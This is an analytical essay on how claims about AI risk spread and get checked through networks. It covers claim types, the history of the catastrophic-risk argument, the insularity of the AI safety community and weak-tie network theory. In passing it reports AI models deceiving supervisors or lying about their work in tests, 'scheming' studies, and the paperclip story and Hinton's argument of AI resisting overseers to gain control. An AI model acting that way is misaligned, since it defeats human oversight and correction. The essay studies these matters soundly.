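# How claims about AI risk spread and get checked through professional and public networks

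## What kinds of claims about AI risk circulate, and by what routes?

An *AI risk claim* is any statement that artificial intelligence (AI) does or may cause serious harm, whether it concerns a single chatbot or the survival of humanity. These claims start with the companies that build AI systems, non-profit research groups, some university departments and a few online forums. Most people meet them later, in a newspaper, a podcast, a social media post or a remark from an acquaintance who follows the subject. Sociologists and network scientists have long studied how information and beliefs pass between people who barely know one another, and their findings bear on whether AI risk claims are properly checked as they spread.

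Claims about AI risk refer to very different harms. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared two American documents meant to make AI safe. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights deals with discrimination, bias and other unintended harm from systems in ordinary use. California's bill SB 1047 deals with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other, so two people who agree that "AI is unsafe" may have different harms in mind.

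### Five kinds of claim

A test result records what a particular system did under particular conditions, such as how often a model deceived its supervisor during a set task. Checking it means running the test again with the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same scoring rule. A competent team that has all of these might need days or weeks, but teams often lack them because developers keep the top language models closed to outsiders, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* noted. Settling what the result means can take longer, because a rerun would show whether the behaviour recurs but not whether it is right to call it "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The same article quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, where they think confirmation bias led capable people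 astray.

An incident report describes harm or a near miss that occurred outside a test, such as an automated system deleting a company's records. Investigators can't rerun the event, so they need the logs, the software version and statements from the people involved. Whoever holds the logs often has the most to lose from disclosing them. Investigators may confirm within days that something happened but need months to find out why, and sometimes the records no longer exist.

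Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are called *timelines*, and they should include a date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that the "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, would come in 2045 (Burden and colleagues, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*), so nobody can finally judge his forecast for another two decades. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, declared in 1957 that machines would achieve human intelligence "in a visible future" (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*), which is too vague to be clearly proven wrong. Critics can still examine the data and model behind a forecast within weeks, without waiting for its date, as readers did with AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress published in 2025.

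A probability judgement is harder to check. Burden and colleagues cite one careful evaluation that put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that outcome will favour the 5% estimate over a 50% estimate by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.50), and a 0.1% estimate over the 5% one by a factor of about 1.05 (0.999 divided by 0.95). A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of who judged well. A critic can instead examine the steps that produced the number, or look at how the same person's probabilities have fared on many other questions, which takes years of record-keeping.

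The last kind of claim is the argument, which was historically the first to appear in this field. Burden and colleagues summarise the classic one. It holds that AI progress will jump suddenly to a general, goal-directed system able to dominate the world, and that almost any goal would lead such a system towards catastrophe, since resources and freedom from interference help with nearly everything. Building one without great care would therefore end in disaster. Burden and colleagues then test these steps. The research group AI Impacts studied past technologies and found that sudden leaps were rare, but they reply that gradual progress could end just as badly. A critic named Garfinkel objected that what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the goals we will build into AI, just as most conceivable aeroplanes have some windows open but nobody builds those. Burden and colleagues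 call the evidence on that point unclear and still judge the whole argument plausible. This sort of checking takes decades when few people do it. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea of runaway machine intelligence in 1965, and the scrutiny that Burden and colleagues describe mostly came after 2014.

Some arguments can be turned into calculations, which makes them faster to check. Khatchadourian relates that in 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer became concerned that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that a later study found this unreasonable for the weapons then in development. Physicists had equations for studying that risk, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said that his own field had no comparable framework for studying the risk from AI. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February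 28, 2014* (2014), he proposed a retreat of about a dozen researchers and expected useful technical results to take a few more years of work.

### A network of eight people

The vocabulary of network research is easiest to learn from a small invented example. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev work in one AI laboratory and talk every day. Emil, Farah and Goran work together in a ministry. Hana writes a newsletter. She exchanges messages with Dev a few times a year, and occasionally with Emil and Farah, who read the newsletter. Ana and Goran were students together and write to each other at New Year.

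Every such link is a *tie*. The laboratory and the ministry are *clusters*, groups whose members mostly have ties to one another. Hana is a *bridge* because she connects two clusters that would otherwise have almost no ties between them. A single tie that does this is also called a bridge. Ana and Goran have a *weak tie* because they seldom interact and share few contacts. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter made weak ties famous in 1973.) Their tie is also a *long tie* because without it they would be four steps apart, through Dev, Hana and Emil. Weak ties need not be long. Hana hardly knows Farah, but both know Emil, so they would still be only two steps apart if they stopped writing to each other.

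Ben finds in a test that a model lied about its work, and he tells his three colleagues over lunch. Dev passes it to Hana, who puts it in her newsletter. Emil and Farah read it there and each mention it to Goran, who has already heard it from Ana. Each contact with the claim is an *exposure*, and Goran has had three, from three different people. *Adoption* means taking up the claim, however a given study defines that. *Vetting* is any check of the claim against evidence by someone other than its author, such as a journal referee or a colleague. Nobody vetted Ben's claim. If Chloe had rerun the test before Dev wrote to Hana, everyone in the ministry would have received a checked claim, but Goran would have had no way of knowing it had been checked.

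Real clusters exist, though their boundaries are less clear. AEI's *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* describes two cultures, one in Washington whose members think about AI in terms of law and regulatory scope, and one around San Francisco whose members think about safety and alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values).

### Hearing, repeating, believing and acting

Goran may hear Ben's claim three times and believe none of it. He may repeat it to his minister because it is interesting, or believe it and keep quiet. Hearing a claim, believing it, repeating it and acting on it occur separately more often than one might expect. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist whom the main professional association of AI researchers elected president in 2007, organized a meeting on the long-term dangers of AI. He told Khatchadourian that he did so because it would be useful even for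 people who thought the scenarios crazy, a reason that did not require much belief in them. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to make the subject respectable, told the same journalist that one reason academics had stayed away from it was that they did not want others to take them for crackpots. That fear can keep people who privately take an idea seriously from repeating it.

Studies of how claims about AI risk spread measure different things. View counts measure exposure at best, reposts and citations measure repetition, and surveys measure stated belief. Signatures, donations and resignations are actions. A result about one of these does not apply to the others without further evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reports that about 300 research groups had applied by the end of March 2015 for money to study how to keep AI beneficial.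 That is a lot of action, but it is weak evidence of belief, since research groups apply for grants partly because they need funding.

### The routes in use

Developers publish test results in research papers and in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards, and they decide what to include. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described a review by policy, communications and legal staff whose comments were mostly about appearances rather than rigour. A former researcher at OpenAI said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This is limited testimony from one company, but if it is accurate, review before publication favours good news over warnings, whatever the evidence for either.

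Researchers inside and outside the companies post *preprints*, papers they make public before independent specialists have reviewed them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI added that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter (now X) before the conference. Papers therefore get much of their exposure before formal review ends.

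Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a discussion site of the "rationalist" community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Posts on both sites get quick, detailed criticism, which is a form of vetting, but the critics tend to come from the same circle as the author. Writers must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and the moderators do not consider a job in the field sufficient. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they avoided the usual conferences. According to Transformer, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

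Newsletters, blogs and podcasts carry claims out of the forums to people who would never read those forums. *Transformer* is one such newsletter. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a large part of AI safety research, so *Transformer* is fairly close to the community whose insularity it complains about. Informal writing can also reach people with money. When the charity evaluator GiveWell examined AI risk, it referred readers who wanted a short introduction to two posts by the blogger Tim Urban. It acknowledged in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that its main source on recent AI progress had been conversations with researchers.

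On X and YouTube, a claim usually appears with a well-known name or face but without its evidence. The press also selects which views to report. Khatchadourian thought that both sides had been caricatured, as doom or reprieve from doom, because the argument took place in blogs and popular media rather than peer-reviewed journals. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex blog post, complained that journalists kept quoting the same couple of sceptical researchers without asking whether others disagreed.

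Officials often hear claims in person. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI safety field long preferred closed-door meetings and dense blog posts to wider publicity because it thought the people who draft policy were the ones worth reaching. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that this approach worked better in 2023, when politicians had few fixed views on AI, than it does now that they have heard the main arguments and associate them with one party.

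### How the idea of catastrophic risk travelled, 2000 to 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom came from the same circle. In 1996 Bostrom joined an online discussion group of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organization of enthusiasts for radical technology. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Khatchadourian links it to the same group through a founder who had been a member. Yudkowsky first wanted to build a safe superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, and only later began warning about unsafe ones.

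Bostrom's six-page *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), published in a volume on decision making, gave the worry an academic form. It is the source of the field's best-known example, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. Without needing any malice, the system works out that the Earth and its inhabitants are usable material, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it because stopping means fewer paperclips. Bostrom and Yudkowsky went on working together, and two university presses published ideas that had come from an internet mailing list. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* lists a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky in an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited, and *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is a chapter the two men wrote together for a Cambridge handbook.

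Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, is the clearest example of someone who carried these claims beyond this circle. He told Edge, an online magazine, that he came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2009, met him, began to donate, and then introduced the scattered organizations to one another. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and the Future of Life Institute with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. He says he took in the arguments, repackaged them in his own words and lent them his reputation, but he does not claim to have tested them.

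AI researchers heard the idea early and mostly did not accept it. At Horvitz's meeting at Asilomar in California, the long-term panel concluded that the danger could not be assessed without more technical work. It also hinted that the "perception of urgency" came largely from enthusiasts outside the field. Bart Selman of Cornell, who co-organized the panel, recalled that people there found the idea interesting but did not think it would happen.

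Russell changed this more than anyone. By February 2014 he sat on the advisory board of Tallinn's Cambridge centre, and in his conversation with GiveWell he cited Bostrom's paperclip argument and recommended consulting Bostrom, Horvitz and Selman. Later that year Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, with public praise from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter on beneficial AI, which thousands signed, and that spring he retold the paperclip story to Quanta Magazine. He had also raised the subject himself nine years before Bostrom's paper, in a section of the 1994 first edition of his textbook entitled "What if we do succeed?" For outsiders, he largely added professional standing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) said, only half in jest, that Russell's *Human Compatible* mattered as an artifact, apart from its contents, because its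 author was a leading computer scientist and the earlier book was by a philosopher.

Geoffrey Hinton had even more standing, having shared a Turing Award for the neural-network research that modern AI depends on. In May 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought the danger "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Many outlets repeated the remark, including The Millennial Source in *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the "Godfather of AI," leave Google?* (2023). Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) observed that insiders' concerns were drawing particular attention. Two days after the interview, Hinton told a conference that an AI able to set its own subgoals would quickly find control a useful one, since control helps with everything else. The same reasoning leads the system in the paperclip story to resist its overseers,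 but it is unclear whether Hinton got it from Bostrom or Russell. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* records technical reasons for his change of mind, chiefly that copies of a model can share at once whatever any of them learns, and names nobody who persuaded him. The documented chain of introductions runs from Yudkowsky through Tallinn to the universities and Russell, and only a resemblance between arguments connects it to Hinton.

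### Filter or conduit

CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* reports that Russell once said critics had refuted many unconvincing arguments about AI risk but left the more substantial ones, from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, largely unchallenged. An argument can go unchallenged because able people looked for a flaw and found none, or because few of them looked.

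On one view, loose networks filter out weak claims without needing a referee. To get from a mailing list to a textbook author and then to a newspaper, a claim has to strike many separate people as worth passing on, and each of them has a reputation to lose and knows things the others don't. The rival view is that these networks spread claims that nobody on the path has checked, because each person relies on the one before or on the fame of whoever spoke last. Transformer raises the concern that groupthink may pass for truth within a small community. If the first view is right, claims that spread widely should be sound more often than claims that stall. On the second view, how far a claim spreads is a poor guide to whether it is sound, and a false claim can spread further than a true one because someone famous repeated it.

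## How closely knit are the communities that produce these claims?

People who pass a claim along test it better if they think differently from one another. Ten friends with the same training may all miss a flaw that a stranger would spot. The people who relay claims about AI from a mailing list to a newspaper therefore filter them better if they are independent of one another in their work, income and opinions.

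### Epistemic communities and invisible colleges

In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas had studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where ecologists who agreed on these points helped governments adopt a common plan even though those governments were often at odds. He argued that officials who face a technical problem they don't understand turn to people who appear to understand it, so a small group that agrees can have a large effect on policy.

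Matthew Macines, a doctoral researcher in Australia, proposes to refine this explanatory theory into advice on when policymakers should defer to experts on AI, according to RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*. He assumes that the researchers who warn of catastrophe are broadly right, or at least that the stakes give policymakers decisive reason to assume so, which many AI experts would dispute.

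In the early 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived a seventeenth-century phrase, the *invisible college*, to describe informal networks of modern scientists. The sociologist Diana Crane built on his usage in a 1972 book. She asked researchers in two specialties, one in mathematics and one in rural sociology, whom they worked with and who had influenced them. Many belonged to small groups around a few very productive people, and those few kept in touch across universities, so news of a result could reach most of the specialty long before it appeared in print. A field can be an invisible college without being an epistemic community, because its members have to be in contact but don't have to agree about anything.

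### Recruits and research

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied Haas's term to AI safety in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, April 2024). They use it more loosely than he did, to mean a community with clearly defined values and shared methods of producing knowledge, so its members need neither recognized expertise nor a common policy. They examined the community at four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls this method an ethnography.

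Ahmed and her colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future. She chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, because recruits go on to write papers and forecasts that give the next recruits reasons to join. According to a summary by CITP, the Princeton research centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, members then spread out through companies, universities and policy organizations, which keeps their ideas in the wider debate.

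Much of this would also describe economics or physics, whose graduates write the papers that attract new students. The loop does harm if it keeps out people who would have objected, but showing that would take a comparison with other fields. Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community in detail and deliberately left out parallel ones, such as AI ethics. They report that in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the community's organizations and projects. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on, so it can't have depended on a single donor.

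The study at first drew little argument from the people it described. A post sharing its abstract and introduction on one of the community's forums received three comments, mostly about the long paragraphs and the difficulty of finding the main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* replies more fully, accepting that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and runs some risk of intellectual monoculture. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge the results.

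Critics of the field have used the study in harsher arguments. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites it beside work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the intellectual roots of AI safety to a second wave of eugenics. Even if that history is right, it can't show whether a particular test result is valid. Ahmed herself later went further than the paper. The notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community sustained by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency" and trace much of the field to American anti-China sentiment. Fear of China may well explain some of the field's recent support in Washington, but it explains less about the field's beginnings, since Bostrom's 2003 paperclip argument doesn't depend on a rival country.

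### Money, jobs and friendships

AI safety easily passes Crane's test of contact. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into non-profits, universities and individual researchers working on advanced AI. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organizations in the field turn to donors who already worry about AI. These donors often have strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. A small, close-knit group of them also pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Applications to one of these, MATS, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, so the field has many newcomers, but many of them enter through the same programmes.

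The clearest case in the article is METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies that build such models, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and two other organizations close to effective altruism. Paul Christiano connects METR to a developer, a government agency and a funder. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. By the time of the article, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

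Many of the ties are personal. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some members of the effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and talk online only with other members. The article notes that academics also often marry each other, and that they have a name for the difficulty couples face in finding jobs at the same university. However, one partner in an academic couple seldom tests a product that the other sells.

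Formal publications show traces of the same pattern. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026, maps collaboration in a selection of AI safety publications and finds that people with hybrid credentials connect universities to companies. A few people also held the network together in the specialties Crane studied.

### The gap between safety and ethics

A closely knit group can still have many ties to neighbouring groups. The field closest to AI safety is AI ethics, which studies harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination and surveillance. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the distance between the two fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

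Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. Since the terms let in many irrelevant papers, they used a language model to classify whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic, based on its title and abstract. In a sample of 120 decisions, the model's answers matched one human reader's in 109 cases and another's in 113. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 609 papers were mixed. They then scored authors in the same way across all their papers, dropped everyone with a single paper, and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together.

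*Homophily* here is the share of collaboration links that join two people from the same camp, safety or ethics. It was 83.1%, whereas two equal-sized camps whose members collaborated regardless of affiliation would score about 50%. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links inside their own camp, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the camps counts in each camp's figure but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the camps, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, were within a camp.

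Part of that result comes from the method. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which pushes their labels the same way. Someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers can't have written together, because their joint paper would have to be both. Every link between the camps must therefore involve someone with both kinds of paper. These mixed authors make up 51% of the network, and Roytburg and Miller evidently assigned each of them to one side. Their statistical checks compare the real network with versions that have randomly shuffled labels or rewired links. Both procedures break the connection between a person's label and their co-authors, so neither can correct for it. The 83.1% figure probably overstates how separately these people work.

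Roytburg and Miller also looked for researchers who connect safety and ethics. The shortest path between two researchers is the chain of co-authors with the fewest links. The top 1% of authors by *degree* (the number of people they have written with), about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers, but nearly all of the concentration comes from the ordinary shape of scientific collaboration, in which a few people write with very many others. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled over the same network, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the shortest paths and the top 5% on 86.4%.

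A third measure suggests a modest gap between the camps. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Pairs of safety researchers were connected more often than these cross-camp pairs (23.6%), but pairs of ethics researchers were connected less often (15.0%). At seven links, the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average for pairs within a camp was not statistically significant.

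The choice of terms also matters. "Jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and "interpretability" are on the safety list, while "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list. A paper proposing regulation to prevent human extinction would probably count as mixed, and a security engineer who has never heard of Yudkowsky may count as pure safety. The study's safety camp is therefore much broader than the community Ahmed and her colleagues describe.

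Conference papers also cover the two fields unevenly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its newest work often appears in preprints and blogs. AI ethics has two such conferences, which supplied 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual authors, and 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences. They compared the topics of these papers instead of the people who wrote them, and found that the fields overlap in their concern about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

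Ideas can spread between people who never write a paper together. Jaan Tallinn carried Yudkowsky's arguments to Cambridge and MIT by meeting people and giving money, which a map of co-authors would not show. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network measures active collaboration and leaves out influence through reading.

### Disagreement inside the field

An epistemic community in Haas's full sense would agree on causes, evidence and policy. McLean (2024) reports in *Big Picture AI Safety* that 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, revealed more disagreement than he had expected.

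Seven of the 17 at least partly accepted the standard story about causes, in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, and two rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, said the older arguments had imagined AI as a literal-minded genie, whereas current language models can usually infer what a user wants from a few words. He thought a takeover would happen only if a person asked for it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%. She worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent, and put the chance of that at about 5%.

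The experts also differed over what counts as good evidence. Nine thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Evan Hubinger defended the theorists, arguing that until recently there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. On policy, seven wanted regulation of AI development and two said they were unenthusiastic about it. Three favoured slowing development in some way, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

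McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so a count such as "two rejected it" is a minimum. He also chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, so the interviews are good evidence that disagreement exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, so the most pessimistic group is missing. Everyone he approached already took the idea of existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

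Haas's concept therefore fits the field only in part. People in the field share a worry, and often a vocabulary, but they disagree about the mechanism, the evidence and the remedy. But political influence does not seem to require full agreement. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, found signs of the community's relevance in an AI roadmap by a bipartisan group of US senators, which included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. The senators could accept that AI carries risks without choosing between rival accounts of how a catastrophe would happen.

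### Opinions among AI experts more widely

Opinions vary more outside the safety field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, after emailing 1,090 (a response rate of about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. In the first, people who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. In the second, people who expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

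These are clusters of opinions, and Field did not ask which experts knew each other. The clusters also don't prove that experts divide into two groups, because the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two outlooks.

The survey's best-known result is that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper gives 77%). But 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares total about 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably thought that someone should be thinking about catastrophe, but that people talk about it too much. The 78% is therefore good evidence that concern is respectable among those who answered, but little evidence of how large they think the danger is.

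Field also asked about the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the term for the reasoning behind the paperclip story, and 58% had at most heard of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. People who knew less tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowing about instrumental convergence was weakly correlated (−0.23) with thinking the risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

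Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. That may be true, but the correlation between familiarity and worry would also arise if worried people read about the subject and people who find it far-fetched don't. People may also pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from belonging to the community. The sample included a few safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the survey. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them answered. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27, so even a handful of them could strengthen the correlation.

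A sceptic could just as easily use the same reasoning to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work, since Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

The survey included an experiment, which is a better way to separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents to read an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. He then asked about their beliefs again. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. However, with 87 people divided among four texts, the experiment could have detected only a large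 change, and reading an excerpt for five minutes is a poor substitute for years of familiarity with the arguments.

### What closeness gains and costs

Close ties save time for people who think they have little of it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been selecting people for a new team, told Transformer that an applicant he knows is much easier to assess than a random person online. Noah Siegel told McLean that jargon can also speed up the exchange of ideas, though he thought the field used far too much of it. The small pool of talent also has an innocent explanation, since AI safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade and got to know one another.

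The same habits can narrow what people study. Transformer's example is *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. It excited McLean's interviewees more than any other research direction, with six in favour and two against. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to the subject kept rediscovering existing methods because they did not engage with the conferences where those methods had been published. None of this proves that the direction was wrong, since good research can also attract enthusiasm and money. But its popularity is weaker evidence of its merit when the same few people influence what gets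 funded and what gets admired.

Richard Ngo told McLean that people who already worry about AI risk have an advantage in getting jobs and grants in the field. Employers have an obvious reason to prefer such people, but this means agreement among the staff partly reflects who got hired. Four of the 17 thought that people in the field do not think enough for themselves.

Conflicts of interest are a separate problem, because a researcher can reason independently and still depend on a company's goodwill. Three interviewees called the field too cosy with the big developers. Those developers' employees may want their own company to win, and may have signed contracts that limit what they can say about it, in some cases for life. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these tensions in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check that. Even if METR's findings about a model are sound,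 a sceptic has grounds to doubt them because of where its staff used to work.

People in the field criticize it despite their close ties. Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees said the field was too insular, and many of the 17 criticized it under their own names in a report that FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, published. But McLean chose interviewees partly for their seniority, and a trainee whose stipend comes from the same small circle of donors would probably find it harder to be so frank.

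Hiring more widely has its own risks. In *casebash's shortform*, the forum user casebash complained that three people from one forecasting and evaluation organization had become involved in a new AI startup. Such organizations benefit from employing people with diverse views, which counters bias, but others will share information with them freely only if they trust the staff not to use it to profit from the AI boom. An organization that responds by hiring only people who share its worries may protect that information better, but it may also lose the colleagues most likely to question its results.

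## Do weak ties spread belief in AI risk, or only news of it?

People outside a close-knit field usually hear from it through an acquaintance of one of its members. These weak ties spread news well, but it is harder to say whether they also spread belief, since many people who hear of a danger never worry about it. Network researchers have disagreed about this for almost twenty years.

### Why news comes through acquaintances

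Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) starts from the hypothesis that the stronger the tie between two people, the larger the share of their combined contacts whom both know. Close friends meet each other's friends, so if Ana in the AI laboratory is close to both Ben and Chloe, it would be odd if Ben and Chloe had never met.

Bridges are therefore nearly always weak ties, although most weak ties are not bridges. If Dev and Hana, the newsletter writer, were close friends instead of occasional correspondents, Hana would soon know Ana, Ben and Chloe too, and her tie to Dev would be one of several routes out of the laboratory.

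Members of a cluster mostly hear the same things, so a close friend's news is often old. An acquaintance has their own close friends, who know other things. Granovetter (1983) later wrote that two such groups might have no connection at all without the weak tie between them.

Granovetter illustrated the argument with a rumour. If people tell only their close friends, many will hear it two or three times. If they also lose a little interest with each retelling, the rumour will die out within a few cliques. The same number of retellings through weak ties reaches more people, and more distant ones. He conceded in a footnote that if nobody lost interest, almost everyone would hear the rumour eventually, and weak ties would only make it spread faster.

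Granovetter also noticed that risky ideas spread differently from safe ones. A study of public health programmes had found that well-connected officials were the first to adopt safe innovations but left controversial ones to people on the margins, apparently to protect their reputations. In a textile plant in the American South, dozens of workers fell ill and blamed the bites of an insect that probably did not exist. The first to fall ill had almost no friends at the plant, and better-connected workers followed. The idea of catastrophic AI risk spread in a similar way, from enthusiasts on a mailing list to a textbook author and a Turing Award winner. Granovetter guessed that a risky idea needs more early adopters than a safe one before it takes off, and that people with many weak ties are best placed to find them. Jaan Tallinn, who introduced the scattered organizations to one another, fits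 that description.

### Experiments on Facebook and LinkedIn

In 2012 Eytan Bakshy and three colleagues published an experiment on 253 million Facebook users. For randomly chosen pairs of a user and a web link, Facebook hid friends' posts of that link from the user's feed. Users who could see a friend's post were about seven times as likely to share the link as users who couldn't. The second group still shared it occasionally, having found it elsewhere, which gives an idea of how often friends share the same link without influencing each other. A post from a close friend had more effect than one from a distant friend, but people have so many distant friends on Facebook that weak ties accounted for most of the spread of new information.

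*A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) tested Granovetter's theory on jobs, its best-known subject, using experiments on "People You May Know", the LinkedIn feature that suggests new contacts. Between 2015 and 2019 LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of the feature, some of which led people to form more weak ties than others. During the experiments the members formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs. The researchers counted a job as passing along a tie when a member joined a company where a contact had started at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year.

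They measured the strength of a tie in two ways. The first was the number of contacts two members share, divided by the number of people connected to either of them, not counting the two members themselves. If one member has 200 contacts, the other has 300 and they share 20, the strength is 20/478, or about 0.04. The second measure was how often the two members messaged each other.

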